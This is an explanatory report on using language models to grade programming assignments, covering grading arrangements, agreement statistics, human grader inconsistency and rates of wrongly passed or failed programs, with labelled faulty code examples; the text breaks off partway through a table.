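# Academic integrity and fairness when language models grade programming assignments

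## How programming assignments are graded and where language models come in

Programming courses grade students mostly on the programs they write for assigned tasks. Since the 1960s, software called autograders has done some of this grading by running each program against prepared tests and scoring the results. Since about 2023, teachers have also tried large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can read code and comment on it in prose. A model grader is a language model that reads a submission and gives it a grade, feedback or both.

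### What a grade covers

Messer, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Grading and Feedback Tools for Programming Education*, reviewed 121 papers on grading tools and grouped what the tools assess into four categories: correctness, maintainability, readability and documentation. Correctness is whether the program does what the assignment asks, including on edge cases, which are unusual inputs that tend to break programs. It sometimes also covers method, such as whether the student used recursion when the task required it. Maintainability concerns needless complexity and duplicated code. Readability concerns names and layout, and documentation concerns the comments that explain the code. Some courses also grade efficiency.

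An autograder can check how a program behaves when it runs. Its basic tool is the unit test, which runs part of the program on a given input and compares the output with the expected one. Unit tests can check whether the output is correct, though only for the tested inputs, and with a timer they can also measure efficiency. Running a program doesn't reveal its style or documentation. Other software can check the source text against style rules and report that a comment is missing, but it has trouble telling a useful comment from a useless one.

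Teachers have relied on people to grade those parts using a rubric, a written list of criteria with points for each. Messer and colleagues found that most automated grading tools graded correctness, few graded anything else, and the feedback often only listed which tests had failed. The papers they reviewed date from 2017 to 2021, so they describe the gap that language models later came to fill.

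### One faulty function, three graders

Suppose an assignment asks for a Python function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list, and a student submits this:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The search starts from 0 instead of from the first number in the list. For 3, 9, 4 the function correctly returns 9. For −7, −2, −5 it returns 0, which isn't in the list, because no number exceeds 0. Suppose the rubric gives six points, all or nothing, for a correct result on every non-empty list, two for clear code and two for a comment on what the function does, with five points needed to pass. The warranted grade is the grade a submission deserves under the rubric, as tests and careful human grading establish it. Here it is two out of ten. A pass would be a false certification, which is a passing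 grade for a program whose warranted grade is a fail.

With unit tests, the grade depends on which inputs the teacher chooses. The function gets all six points for correctness if the tests use only positive numbers, but loses them if the teacher adds a test with three negative numbers. Such gaps are common in real courses. Alkafaween, Albluwi and Denny (2024), in *Automating Autograding*, examined 26 exercises from an introductory course at the University of Auckland and found that the instructors' own tests had passed 14.6% of the wrong programs. In one exercise, on reversing the digits of a number, 789 submissions passed the tests although they failed on inputs such as 0 and 1000.

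A human grader who knows the mistake will stop at the second line, think of negative numbers and take off six points, but at the end of a long pile the same grader may see a familiar loop and miss the mistake.

A model grader receives the assignment, the rubric and the function as text and produces text. With a fault this familiar, a current model will probably point to the starting value and explain the problem, which a test log alone cannot do. But if the function is never run, the grade depends on the model's prediction of what the code would do. Courses differ in how much they rely on that prediction, and most use one of four arrangements.

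### The model grades alone by reading

A language model is given the task description, the student's code and usually a rubric, and it returns a grade, with or without a reason. In *Benchmarking AI Models for Grading CS Assignments Across Multiple Domains*, Horváth, Tomaščík and colleagues (2026) asked models for a whole number from 0 to 100 and, in one version, a justification of at most twenty words. In *Rubric Is All You Need*, Pathak and colleagues (2025) found that models grade code substantially better with a rubric for the particular exercise than with a general one.

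A language model can grade code without tests, even if the code won't run. However, it can give credit to incorrect code that resembles a solution. In the study by Horváth and colleagues, a small LLaMA model often gave full credit to incomplete programs. The models in that study are old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

A much larger test comes from Codio, which runs a platform for teaching programming. In *One Workflow to Grade Them All*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the American Society for Engineering Education (ASEE), Chandarana and Ramachandra (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 regrade 14,000 past submissions to 70 Python exercises. Both researchers work at Codio, so this is evidence from a vendor. The model first turned each exercise's existing tests into a rubric, with one item per test. It then received the instructions, a sample solution, the student's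 code and the rubric, and marked each item correct or incorrect without running any code.

The model matched the autograder on 96% of 40,956 such judgments. It marked 0.9% of the checks that the autograder had passed as incorrect, but it marked 10.8% of those that the autograder had failed (1,378 of 12,703) as correct. Chandarana and Ramachandra offer three explanations: the original test was too strict, the rubric item had lost a condition, or the model was wrong. They have not determined which explanation applies to each case, so some unknown part of that 10.8% is model error. As a next step, they propose running the tests and giving the model the results.

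### The model sees test results

In that arrangement, the autograder runs first. The model then receives the log of passed and failed tests, along with the code and the rubric, and returns an explanation and often a score. If the log shows that `largest` returned 0 where the test expected −2, the model only has to explain the failure rather than predict the function's output.

Flaws in the tests can carry over into the model's output. If the test suite has no negative numbers, a program that mishandles them can pass every test, and the model, seeing no failures in the log, may give the student a fluent explanation of why the wrong program is right. A faulty test produces a false rejection, a judgment that a correct program is incorrect, and the model supplies a plausible reason for it.

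Joining several programs together also creates more points at which processing a submission can fail. In *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses*, Qiu, Azimi and Lensky (2026) describe building such a system and trying it in a 191-student engineering course at UNSW Canberra. The system processed 79 of 120 submissions. It flagged the other 41 for manual review and gave them a provisional zero, which looks the same on a mark sheet as a zero for worthless work until somebody clears it. One published sample of the model's feedback includes a comment that the code is missing, although the researchers had selected submissions for completeness. For the 79, the model's scores did not correlate significantly with the tutors' marks.

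### The model writes the tests

A model can also help write the tests before any student submits code. Alkafaween and colleagues gave GPT-4 each problem statement and a reference solution (the teacher's own correct program). GPT-4 produced test inputs, the reference solution supplied the expected outputs, and an ordinary autograder used both to test the students' programs. GPT-4 was given no student code, and every student's program was run on the same tests.

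They ran 26,787 student programs through both sets of tests. Only 0.2% of the wrong programs passed GPT-4's tests, while 14.6% passed the instructors' tests. Both figures are probably too low, because they counted any program that passed both suites as correct without further checking. However, 7.2% of the correct programs failed GPT-4's tests, while none failed the instructors' tests.

Nearly all of those rejections came from two exercises in which GPT-4 had written inputs that the assignment ruled out. The paper's own example is a function that reports which of two numbers is larger. A bad test calls it with 7 and 7. One correct program prints "First", another prints "Second" and another prints nothing. Only a program that happens to behave like the reference solution passes.

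Bad model-written tests are still a problem, even though GPT-4 is long out of date. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026), the reference solution failed 24% of the model-written test cases. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) found 72.1% of model-written tests usable, and points out that coverage tools, which measure how much of a program the tests run, cannot detect a wrong expected result.

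Running the reference solution through the tests first catches many of these. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), model-written suites that accepted the reference solution rejected at most 5% of other correct programs. But if the expected output came from the reference solution, the reference passes automatically and the check can't catch the 7-and-7 kind of mistake, so somebody still has to compare the test inputs with the assignment.

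### The model proposes and a person decides

The last arrangement adds human review, in which a person checks the model's grade and can change it before it counts. *Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026) describes its use in a spring 2026 machine-learning course with 24 students at Carnegie Mellon University in Qatar. The students submitted notebooks, which combine code, text and figures. The model drafted a rubric from a reference solution, and staff edited it. For each question, the model then returned a score, feedback, a confidence label and, where needed, a flag for review. Staff reviewed every score before release.

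Running the tool once on the whole class cost about $2.41, compared with an estimated ten hours of grading by hand. This comparison overstates the savings because it leaves out the time staff spent on review, which nobody measured. Hajizada and colleagues were also evaluating a system they had built.

This arrangement encourages reviewers to approve grades without checking them. A reviewer who sees "10/10, high confidence" above the faulty `largest` has less reason to examine the second line than one who starts from a blank mark sheet. Confidence labels let staff check the doubtful cases first, but a mistake labelled high-confidence may then get the least attention.

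### Practice feedback and grades that count

Teachers distinguish formative assessment, which helps students learn, from summative assessment, which measures them against a standard and usually counts toward a qualification. Courses typically show students all the tests for practice work, as Messer and colleagues describe, but hide some or all of them for work that counts, so that students can't write the expected answers into the program.

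An error is more serious in a grade that counts toward a degree than in feedback on a practice exercise, because the student can retry the exercise but the grade stays on the record unless someone notices the mistake. Misleading feedback on practice work may still do harm. In the classroom study, students who received faulty test cases went on to do substantially worse than those who received valid ones, though this is only an association. Queen Mary University of London's *AI for marking what it can and cannot do in university assessment* makes a similar distinction between feedback and grades. It advises staff to keep rule-based autograders for coding tests and to let models draft feedback, but not to make a model the final marker of open-ended work.

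### Who uses model graders, and why

No good figures exist for how often faculty use AI to grade code, and the nearest ones, which cover all subjects, are low. The Chronicle of Higher Education cites a survey by the American Association of Colleges and Universities in which 11% of faculty used AI to grade at some level. It also cites Anthropic's analysis of 74,000 conversations between its own model, Claude, and people with higher-education email addresses in May and June 2025; 7% involved assessing students. In a University of British Columbia survey, 7% of the 288 faculty who used generative AI for teaching used it for grading, and 18% used it to draft feedback. These percentages have different bases and shouldn't be averaged. The Chronicle expects AI grading to grow as the big course platforms add tools for it.

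*How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment?* (Daka, 2026) describes a compulsory software design module at Imperial College London with about 230 students. A language model checks weekly exercises against a detailed rubric, and a conventional algorithm turns its findings into a mark that counts for a small share of the module. Students get feedback within three working days. Robert Chatley, the teacher who introduced the system, compared it with human marking from earlier years. In his own assessment of the tool, it was usually right where the two differed widely.

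Class size is the most common reason given for grading with language models. Gordon, Denny and colleagues (2026) surveyed programming educators in 49 countries for the *ACM Task Force on Generative AI and Programming Assessment Final Report*, and 12% of the courses described had more than 250 students. Qiu and colleagues had almost 600 notebooks a semester to mark, tutors who applied the rubric unevenly, and students who wanted feedback well before the deadline. In UNSW's *Automated Assessment with AI-Powered Feedback*, the developer promises feedback within minutes and the same criteria for everyone, and discloses having founded MarkMyWorks.com. Speed is easy to verify, but whether the grades are right is harder to check, so developers' own claims about it carry less weight.

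### Accuracy, fairness and integrity

A grader is accurate if it gives each submission the grade it deserves, which for the faulty `largest` is two out of ten. Agreement between graders is evidence of accuracy, but it can mislead, because models with a shared blind spot would all pass the same wrong function. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (Jukiewicz, 2025) found that models agreed closely with one another but only moderately with teachers.

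Fairness means giving the same work the same grade, regardless of who wrote it or when it was graded. In this narrow sense, a grader is fair even if it gives identical submissions the same wrong mark. A grader that is accurate on average can still be unfair if renaming a variable changes the grade.

Integrity means that the grade reflects the student's own competence. It fails when a student manipulates the grader, or when the grade is right for the code but an AI system wrote it. The second problem has already changed how people teach. Christian Kästner, who teaches a software course at Carnegie Mellon, writes in *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework assignments* (2026) that he no longer uses work done at home to test students' understanding. The Berkeley mathematician Richard Borcherds now gives credit for handing homework in, whether or not the answers are correct,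 according to *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI* (Greenwood, 2026). Of the programming educators who answered Gordon and colleagues' question about this, 68% had changed their assessments because of generative AI, most often by moving to in-person or proctored exams.

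## How closely model grades match teachers' grades

Researchers usually check a model grader by having it grade work that a teacher has already graded, then comparing the two sets of grades. Published correlations range from slightly below zero to 0.99. Much of that variation comes from differences in the task, the rubric and the class. The same two sets of grades can also appear to match well or poorly depending on the measure used.

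### Measures of agreement

Pearson's correlation shows whether two sets of grades rise and fall together. For a teacher's grades $t_i$ and a model's grades $m_i$, with averages $\bar t$ and $\bar m$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum (t_i-\bar t)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum (t_i-\bar t)^2\,\sum (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that the pairs of grades lie on a rising straight line, but the model's grades may still differ from the teacher's. Mean absolute error is the average gap between the model's grade and the teacher's, in points, regardless of which is higher.

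The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures agreement between graders of the same work, where 1 is perfect agreement. It has several versions. The most useful one for grades is the share of all variation that comes from differences between students:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_{\text{students}}}{V_{\text{students}} + V_{\text{graders}} + V_{\text{leftover}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{graders}}$ grows when one grader is stricter than the other, and $V_{\text{leftover}}$ grows when they disagree about particular students.

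Suppose a teacher gives five students 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and a model gives them 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95. The correlation is perfect, but the mean absolute error is 15 points. With a pass mark of 50, the teacher fails one student and the model passes all five. The variance between students is 250 and the variance between the two graders' averages is 112.5, so the ICC is 250 / 362.5, or 0.69. The first row of this table shows this example, and the other two show different ways that relying on a single number can be misleading.

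| Teacher's grades | Model's grades | Correlation | Mean absolute error | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 55, 65, 75, 85, 95 | 1 | 15 | 0.69 |
| 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 | 1 | 6 | 0.83 |
| 58, 59, 60, 61, 62 | 60, 61, 62, 63, 64 | 1 | 2 | 0.56 |

In the second row, the model pulls every grade toward the middle. Both graders average 60, but the model gives the failing student exactly 50, which is a pass. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites an earlier study of essays in which machine marks clustered in this way. In the third row, the students' grades are so similar that a 2-point difference between graders produces a lower ICC than the 15-point difference in the first row. A low ICC may therefore be due more to a uniform class than to a bad grader. Some studies use a version of the ICC that leaves out $V_{\text{graders}}$,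 which would give the first row a perfect 1.

In *JorGPT*, Cisneros-González, Gordo-Herrera and colleagues (2025) had six models grade 672 student C programs from a course in Spain. Every model's grades correlated with the instructor's at above 0.8. But the instructor's average grade was 4.5 out of 10, a fail, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's grades clustered around 6, a pass.

A steady gap of this kind is fairly easy to correct. Cisneros-González and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the instructor's grade from several models' scores. Its average error was 0.54 points on 125 submissions held back for checking. However, fitting the formula required 547 submissions that the instructors had already graded, and it may not work for another course.

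Comparing the overall shape of two sets of grades is even less informative, because the shapes can match when individual students' grades don't. If a model gave the five students in the example 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40, the two distributions would be identical, but the best student would come last. In the UNSW Canberra trial, the model averaged 60 and the tutors 81, and Qiu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two sets of scores (r = −0.18). The researchers suggest that the model and tutors recognized comparable levels of quality because their scores had a similar shape, but a similar shape doesn't show that.

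### Eighteen models on one course

Jukiewicz collected 6,081 answers over four years from an introductory programming course for cognitive science students. The students took nine tests a year on topics from conditional statements to graphical interfaces. Eighteen models graded every answer. The prompt told each model to work out its own solution, compare the student's with it, and choose one of three grades: correct (1 point), almost correct (0.5) or incorrect (0). It also listed what the class had covered so far and told the model not to deduct points for anything taught later. It did not include rubrics for individual tasks.

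The teachers gave full marks to 63% of the answers and averaged 0.73. Every model was stricter. Claude 3.5 Haiku came closest with an average of 0.61, and GPT-4.1 nano was the harshest with 0.29. GPT-5 averaged 0.41 and gave a zero to 48% of the answers. (The paper's discussion describes the GPT-5 models as generous, but its own counts contradict this.)

The models' agreement with the teachers ranged from an intraclass correlation of 0.20 for GPT-4.1 nano to 0.47 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Jukiewicz calls 0.47 moderate, but the paper also cites a convention under which anything below 0.5 is poor.

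Haiku's lead is surprising because it is a small model and older than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which both scored 0.38. Calculations from the published averages and standard deviations give a correlation with the teachers' grades of about 0.49 for all three models. Haiku's ICC was higher mostly because it graded nearly as generously as the teachers, and there is no sign that it was better at telling good answers from bad ones. The models' strictness is only part of the problem, since agreement would still be only about 0.49 without it.

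The models agreed with one another much more closely than with the teachers. When Jukiewicz used the most common grade among the eighteen models as the reference, the ICC rose to between 0.60 and 0.89, and twelve models exceeded 0.8. Haiku, which matched the teachers best, had the second-lowest ICC against this reference.

This doesn't show that the models were right and the teachers wrong. The comparison is partly circular, because each model's grade helps determine the most common one. The models also had the same prompt and were trained on much of the same public code, so they may well make the same mistakes. Combining graders cancels errors only when the errors are independent. Zhou, Wang and Li (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, tried simple combinations of Grok and GPT on 180 submissions from a graduate software engineering course and got no closer to the human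 grades.

Jukiewicz argues that the common judgment of many models might be steadier than one teacher's, because teachers get tired, miss things and are sometimes too kind. But teachers may also have good reasons to be generous, such as wanting to give credit for a sound idea that the student carried out badly. The study didn't run the disputed programs, which would have shown whether the teachers or the models were right about correctness more often.

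### Debugging problems and weekly assignments

Agreement was far closer on debugging problems, a narrower kind of task in which students have to find and fix the bugs in a faulty program. In a poster for the FLAIRS conference, *A Preliminary Empirical Study of Large Language Models for Grading Debugging Problems*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five models grade answers to two such problems from about 60 students. The rubric gave one point for each bug found and one for each bug fixed, and took off half a point for a fix that broke something else. The lead instructor graded every answer to provide the reference grades.

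The models' grades correlated with teachers' grades at 0.94 to 0.99. The average error was between 0.7 and 1.8 points out of 18 on the first problem, and between 1.0 and 1.4 out of 12 on the second. Even correlations this high aren't enough for choosing a model. On the second problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both reached 0.97, but Claude's average error was 50% larger than Gemini's. The models tended to score slightly low, often because they penalized typing errors that an instructor might overlook. They were most accurate on answers that were nearly perfect or clearly failing. The occasional large errors were mainly on partly correct or unusual answers.

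Several things probably explain the difference between these results and Jukiewicz's. Pang and colleagues gave the grader a list of known bugs with a fixed deduction for each, which left little room for judgment. Scores ranged over 12 or 18 points instead of three grades. They also used newer models and averaged three runs of each, which smooths out some random variation. Because the studies differed in all these ways at once, we can't tell from these two studies how much each difference mattered.

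Ordinary weekly assignments fall in between. *Large Language Model Performance in Automatic Assessment on an Introductory Programming Course*, by Rytilahti, Kaila and Ingman, compares GPT-4o with fifteen human graders on a Python course of more than 500 students at the University of Turku in Finland. Each week's two assignments were worth 20 points in total, and the model used the same rubric as the humans. The researchers also simulated a review board with three calls to GPT-4o. The first graded the work, the second read that grade and could revise it, and the third, as chair, set the final grade.

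On its own, GPT-4o matched the human grade exactly in 35% to 52% of cases, depending on the week. The board raised this to 47% to 63%, and at least 92% of its grades each week were within four points of the human grade. Nearly all of the gain came from the second call, and there was no gain in the first week. A small part of the gain came from reversing deductions that the first call sometimes made for extra curly brackets, which the researchers' software had added to the submissions.

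These figures look weaker given that the human grades averaged between 18.2 and 19.2 out of 20. When most students get full marks, exact agreement is poor evidence that a grader is accurate. By the paper's counts, a grader that gave everybody 20 would have matched the humans on 63% of submissions over the four weeks, while the board matched them on 55%.

Rytilahti and colleagues also looked at individual disagreements and found that some came from GPT-4o's mistakes and others from the course staff's. GPT-4o generated a false claim that Python can't convert the text "+2" into a number, and it took points off a drawing of a snowman for having no eyes, which the assignment hadn't asked for. It also detected real errors that the staff had missed, such as functions that changed a global variable instead of using the value passed to them.

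### How well human graders agree

The best measurement of that error for programming comes from *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2024), a study from King's College London. The researchers recruited 28 students who fitted the usual profile of teaching assistants, from third-year undergraduates to doctoral candidates, 21 of whom had never graded before. They divided the students into seven groups of four, and everyone in a group graded the same 40 Java programs, each a predator-prey simulation from a first-year course. The students gave each program separate letter grades for correctness, code elegance, readability and documentation.

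Messer and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. The average was 0.22 for correctness, 0.10 for elegance, 0.06 for documentation and 0.05 for readability. No group reached 0.667 on any of the four criteria.

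Four graders gave one program a D, a C−, a B+ and an A+ for correctness. The program completed the basic tasks but opened three windows, one of which did nothing. Two graders treated that as a serious fault, while the other two gave more weight to what worked.

The graders were also inconsistent with themselves. Each group's second batch of 20 programs contained one from the first, and 22 of the 28 graders didn't notice. Only one of those 22 gave it the same four grades again. Across all the graders, the grade for correctness changed by an average of 1.79 steps, where one step is the distance from A to A−. In interviews, 24 of the 28 said they had graded consistently.

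These figures probably make human grading look worse than it is in a well-run course. Most of the programs got high grades, which lowers alpha for the same reason that the third row of the table has a low ICC. Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to this, was about 0.6 for all four skills, still below the minimum. Most of the graders were beginners, and the rubric described each grade in general terms, such as "Some tasks are incomplete" for a D. But courses do hire beginners, and the course had used this rubric.

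In *How Effective Are LLM-Implemented Autograders for Programming Assignments Compared to Human Graders?*, Lewis and Chen used these programs and grades to test Llama 3.1 8B at the City University of New York (CUNY). The model is small enough for a university to run on its own machines. It first summarized each program in prose and then judged the summary against the rubric.

A model score counted as accurate if it fell anywhere between the lowest and highest of the four human grades, and 70% of the scores did. This test is generous, since anything from a D to an A+ would count as accurate for the program with three windows.

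Lewis and Chen also compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of submission pairs that two graders rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite order. On a 100-point scale, tau ranged from 0.15 to 0.26 between the model and each human, and from 0.10 to 0.48 between pairs of humans. After conversion to five letter grades, the ranges were 0.38 to 0.49 for the model and 0.21 to 0.54 for the humans. A weak model agreed with each human about as well as the humans agreed with one another, largely because agreement among the humans was low.

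### The standard a model should meet

One possible standard is that a model's grades should match a teacher's as closely as a second teacher's would. Some models already meet this standard in other subjects. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two experts independently graded 65 answers. Their grades had a correlation of only 0.49 and were identical 32% of the time. The better models matched or slightly exceeded that correlation.

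Messer and colleagues reject the level of agreement between teachers as a convenient low bar for judging models. They have a point, because if two teachers' grades differ widely, a model's grades can differ just as widely from both and still meet the standard.

A model can agree with an expert as closely as another expert does and still be well short of perfect. Suppose each expert's grade is the warranted grade plus a random error, and that the errors are independent and equally large. If two such experts correlate at 0.49, then 49% of the variation in each one's grades reflects the work and the rest is error. A perfect grader, who always gave the warranted grade, would correlate with either expert at the square root of 0.49, which is 0.70. A model that reaches 0.49 is therefore well below what a perfect grader would reach, but no model should be expected to reach 0.9 against a single grader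 this unreliable.

Comparing a model's grades with the average of several experts' grades solves part of the problem. Under the same assumptions, a perfect grader would correlate at about 0.89 with the average of four experts, which leaves more room to tell a good model from a mediocre one. Courses can also check correctness by running the programs, which makes the graders' opinions matter less. Readability can't be tested this way, so it is reasonable to require that the model come closer to the average of several careful graders than a typical single grader does.

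The kind of error matters as well as its size. When fifteen people share the grading, their errors vary, and a student may get a harsh grader one week and a lenient one the next. A model that is too strict with everyone is fairer between classmates, and a course can correct for it by scaling the marks, as universities already do when an exam turns out too hard. Scaling won't help if the model misjudges one legitimate way of solving the problem, because then every student who chose it loses points. These averages also don't measure how many students wrongly pass or fail.

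### Whether a better rubric helps

The evidence that exercise-specific rubrics improve grading is narrower than *Rubric Is All You Need* suggests. Pathak and colleagues used two sets of Java programs: 150 solutions to 25 algorithm problems from a practice website, and 80 answers to a university exam in object-oriented programming. They ran the same method, a vote among several models, once with a general rubric and once with a specific one.

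On the algorithm problems, the specific rubric raised the correlation with human grades from 0.56 to 0.83 and the ICC from 0.53 to 0.82. On the exam it made no difference, with a correlation of 0.90 either way. Pathak and colleagues suggest that the exam answers closely resembled the model solution, which the prompt already included, while the algorithm problems allowed several different approaches. The specific rubrics for those problems listed the steps of each approach separately.

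The design probably exaggerates the gain in two ways. The human graders had used the specific rubrics, so a model with the same rubric was bound to have an advantage in matching them. On the algorithm problems, an extra step also identified which of the listed approaches the student had taken. The two human graders settled each grade together, so it is unknown how closely they would have agreed if they had graded separately.

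The model's grades also depend on how it receives the rubric. On the exam, a model that saw all the criteria at once graded higher than the humans by 8% of the available marks. When it judged one criterion at a time, it graded lower than them by 33%, or about 11.5 marks out of 35, because it tended to award no marks for a criterion unless the code met it in full. The correlation with the humans' grades was still 0.74, but the ICC fell to 0.38. The ICC was 0.68 in the version that ignores differences in strictness.

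Staff can also improve a rubric by testing it. Poličar, Curk and colleagues did this in *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) for written answers in a bioinformatics course at the University of Ljubljana, where unit tests continued to grade the code. Teaching assistants graded a quarter of the answers by hand, ran GPT-4o on the same answers and looked at each mismatch. Most of the resulting rubric changes clarified ambiguous criteria. The researchers stopped after one round because further rounds would have fitted the rubric to that model and sample.

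With these rubrics and some graded examples, five of six models matched the assistants on 85% to 90% of criteria, and the smallest model matched them on 75%. These figures somewhat overstate accuracy because the same answers were used to refine the rubrics and to test the models. Rytilahti and colleagues recommend a similar procedure, and a line in the rubric about what the snowman needed would have prevented at least one of their disputes.

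### Newer models

None of these comparisons covers the models released in late 2026. Pang and colleagues tested the most recent models in the group, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the companies that make them have all released stronger ones since.

Better models should make fewer plain mistakes about what code does, like the one about "+2". The Turku results were an early sign of this. On 100 first-week submissions, o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, matched the human grade 67% of the time. GPT-4o alone matched it 51% of the time, at roughly a twentieth of the cost per assignment.

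A more capable model may grade more strictly because it finds more to deduct. In Jukiewicz's comparison, GPT-5 gave lower grades than the older GPT-4o and had a lower ICC with the teachers. Teachers who switch models therefore can't assume that their old calibration still holds, and need to compare the new model's grades with their own on a fresh sample of work.

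## Wrong programs that pass and correct programs that fail

A model's grades can be close to a teacher's on average even though the model passes some programs that don't work and fails some that do. Passing a broken program, a false certification, gives a student credit for a skill they haven't shown. Failing a working program, a false rejection, lowers the student's mark and may send them looking for a fault that isn't there. Either error can happen whenever a model grades code by reading it instead of running it.

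### Reading code and running it

Running a program shows what it outputs for a given input. A model that only reads the program has to predict the output, and it can predict wrongly when the code looks like a familiar program. The function below should return the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. In Python, `a % b` is the remainder after dividing `a` by `b`.

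```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    return gcd(a % b, b)
```

This function looks like Euclid's algorithm, but the arguments in the last line are swapped. It should end with `gcd(b, a % b)`. A grader that checks only the function's overall structure passes it, but one that traces the values finds that `gcd(35, 21)` calls `gcd(14, 21)`, which then keeps calling itself with the same arguments until Python stops with an error. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) asked Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to review the function, and it produced this trace.

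Almost any input exposes that fault. Other faults show up on only a few inputs, and the grader has to think of one of those inputs. In the Auckland course that Alkafaween and colleagues studied, students wrote a function to check whether a word is a palindrome, which reads the same backward. One student added up the character codes in each half of the word and compared the two sums. This function accepts "abba" and rejects most words that aren't palindromes, but it also accepts "abab". The code has a loop, two halves and a comparison, as a correct solution might, so the grader can't tell from its layout which word breaks it.

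Accuracy also depends on whether the model works through the program before or after it gives a verdict. A language model produces text in order, so a verdict that comes first can't draw on an explanation that comes later. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested this on code in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. For three models that normally answer briefly, putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. When the verdict still came first, telling the models to trace the logic step by step tripled the length of their answers but didn't improve accuracy. Making both changes raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points.

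In 15 answers, a model gave its verdict first and then reasoned its way to the opposite one. Putting the reasoning first helped little with models that already reason at length before answering, so a grading prompt that asks for a score before a comment is a poor choice mainly for other models.

### What models get wrong

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), Crupi, Tufano and colleagues had eight models judge 1,405 Java functions and 1,281 Python functions, some written by people and the rest by the models. Each model saw the task description and one function at a time, and the researchers checked its verdict by running the task's tests.

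GPT-4 Turbo performed best of the eight models, but still poorly. In Java it recognized 72% of the correct functions but only 50% of the wrong ones. In Python it recognized 65% of the wrong functions but only 46% of the correct ones. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python.

Crupi and colleagues then read a sample of the errors to find their causes. Of the wrongful acceptances, 37% came from wrong behavior that the model didn't detect, such as a missing check for empty values that the description required. Another 32% occurred because the function depended on code that the model didn't have, and 27% because the description was ambiguous. Teachers can address the last two causes by giving the model the starter code and a complete assignment.

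Hallucination was the most common cause of wrongful rejections, at 33%. The models criticized statements that weren't in the function, or reported that a requirement was missing when the function met it. Misunderstood statements accounted for 19%. These shares cover all eight models, some of which did no better than guessing, so they are only a rough guide to the mistakes of better models.

The published averages imply that GPT-4 Turbo accepted 53% of the human-written Java functions, all of which were correct, compared with 72% of correct functions overall. This gap is a concern for grading student work. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code is less natural to a model than code from other models. Task difficulty may also explain part of the gap, because the human solutions covered every task, while the models' correct solutions were presumably concentrated on the easier ones.

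Real student work produced a different pattern of errors. In *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT*, Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo 514 answers to five Python exam problems, written by first-year students at the University of Barcelona. The prompt included the tests that a correct answer should pass and three sample answers with feedback. Depending on the problem, the model correctly identified 70% to 100% of the wrong programs and 25.5% to 78.5% of the correct ones. On a problem about rearranging a list, it caught every wrong program but rejected about three-quarters of the correct ones.

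That comes to 91% of the wrong programs and 63% of the correct ones across all five problems. So GPT-4 Turbo was too lenient with Java functions from a benchmark and too strict with Python exam answers. Instructors can't tell from a study of other material whether their own grader will be too lenient or too strict.

Students may not notice a false rejection either. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez showed ten students a correct program along with GPT-4 Turbo's feedback, which described problems that didn't exist. Six of the ten believed the feedback, and they rated its usefulness at 3.7 out of 5 on average. The group was small, but the students had taken the same course and were free to run the code.

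### A class of 200

Suppose 200 students submit programs, of which 60 are wrong and 140 are correct. A model grader recognizes 60% of the wrong programs and 85% of the correct ones. It fails 36 of the wrong programs and passes the other 24. It passes 119 of the correct programs and fails the other 21. About 17% of the 143 programs it passes are therefore wrong, and about 37% of the 57 it fails are correct.

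In general, if a class has $W$ wrong programs and $C$ correct ones, and the grader recognizes a share $r_W$ of the first and $r_C$ of the second, then

$$\text{share of passes that are false} = \frac{W(1-r_W)}{W(1-r_W) + C\,r_C}$$

The share of passes and fails that are mistaken depends on how many programs are wrong, as well as on the grader. If 20 of the 200 programs are wrong, the same grader passes 8 wrong programs and 153 correct ones, so 5% of its passes are mistaken. It fails 12 wrong programs and 27 correct ones, so 69% of its fails are mistaken. If 120 programs are wrong, 41% of its passes and 14% of its fails are mistaken. Staff who have time to check only some of the grades should therefore start with the fails on an easy assignment and the passes on a hard one.

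The rates of 60% and 85% are illustrative. They are somewhat better than GPT-4 Turbo's rates on the Java functions and much worse than what models achieved in 2026.

### Asking for explanations and repairs

Students need more than a verdict, so courses usually ask a model grader to explain what is wrong, and sometimes how to fix it. Asking for this can change the verdict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short tasks from three public benchmarks, each with one correct and one faulty program. They compared three prompts. The first asked only whether the code met the requirement, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

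GPT-4o rejected more correct programs with each addition:

| Benchmark | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and repair |
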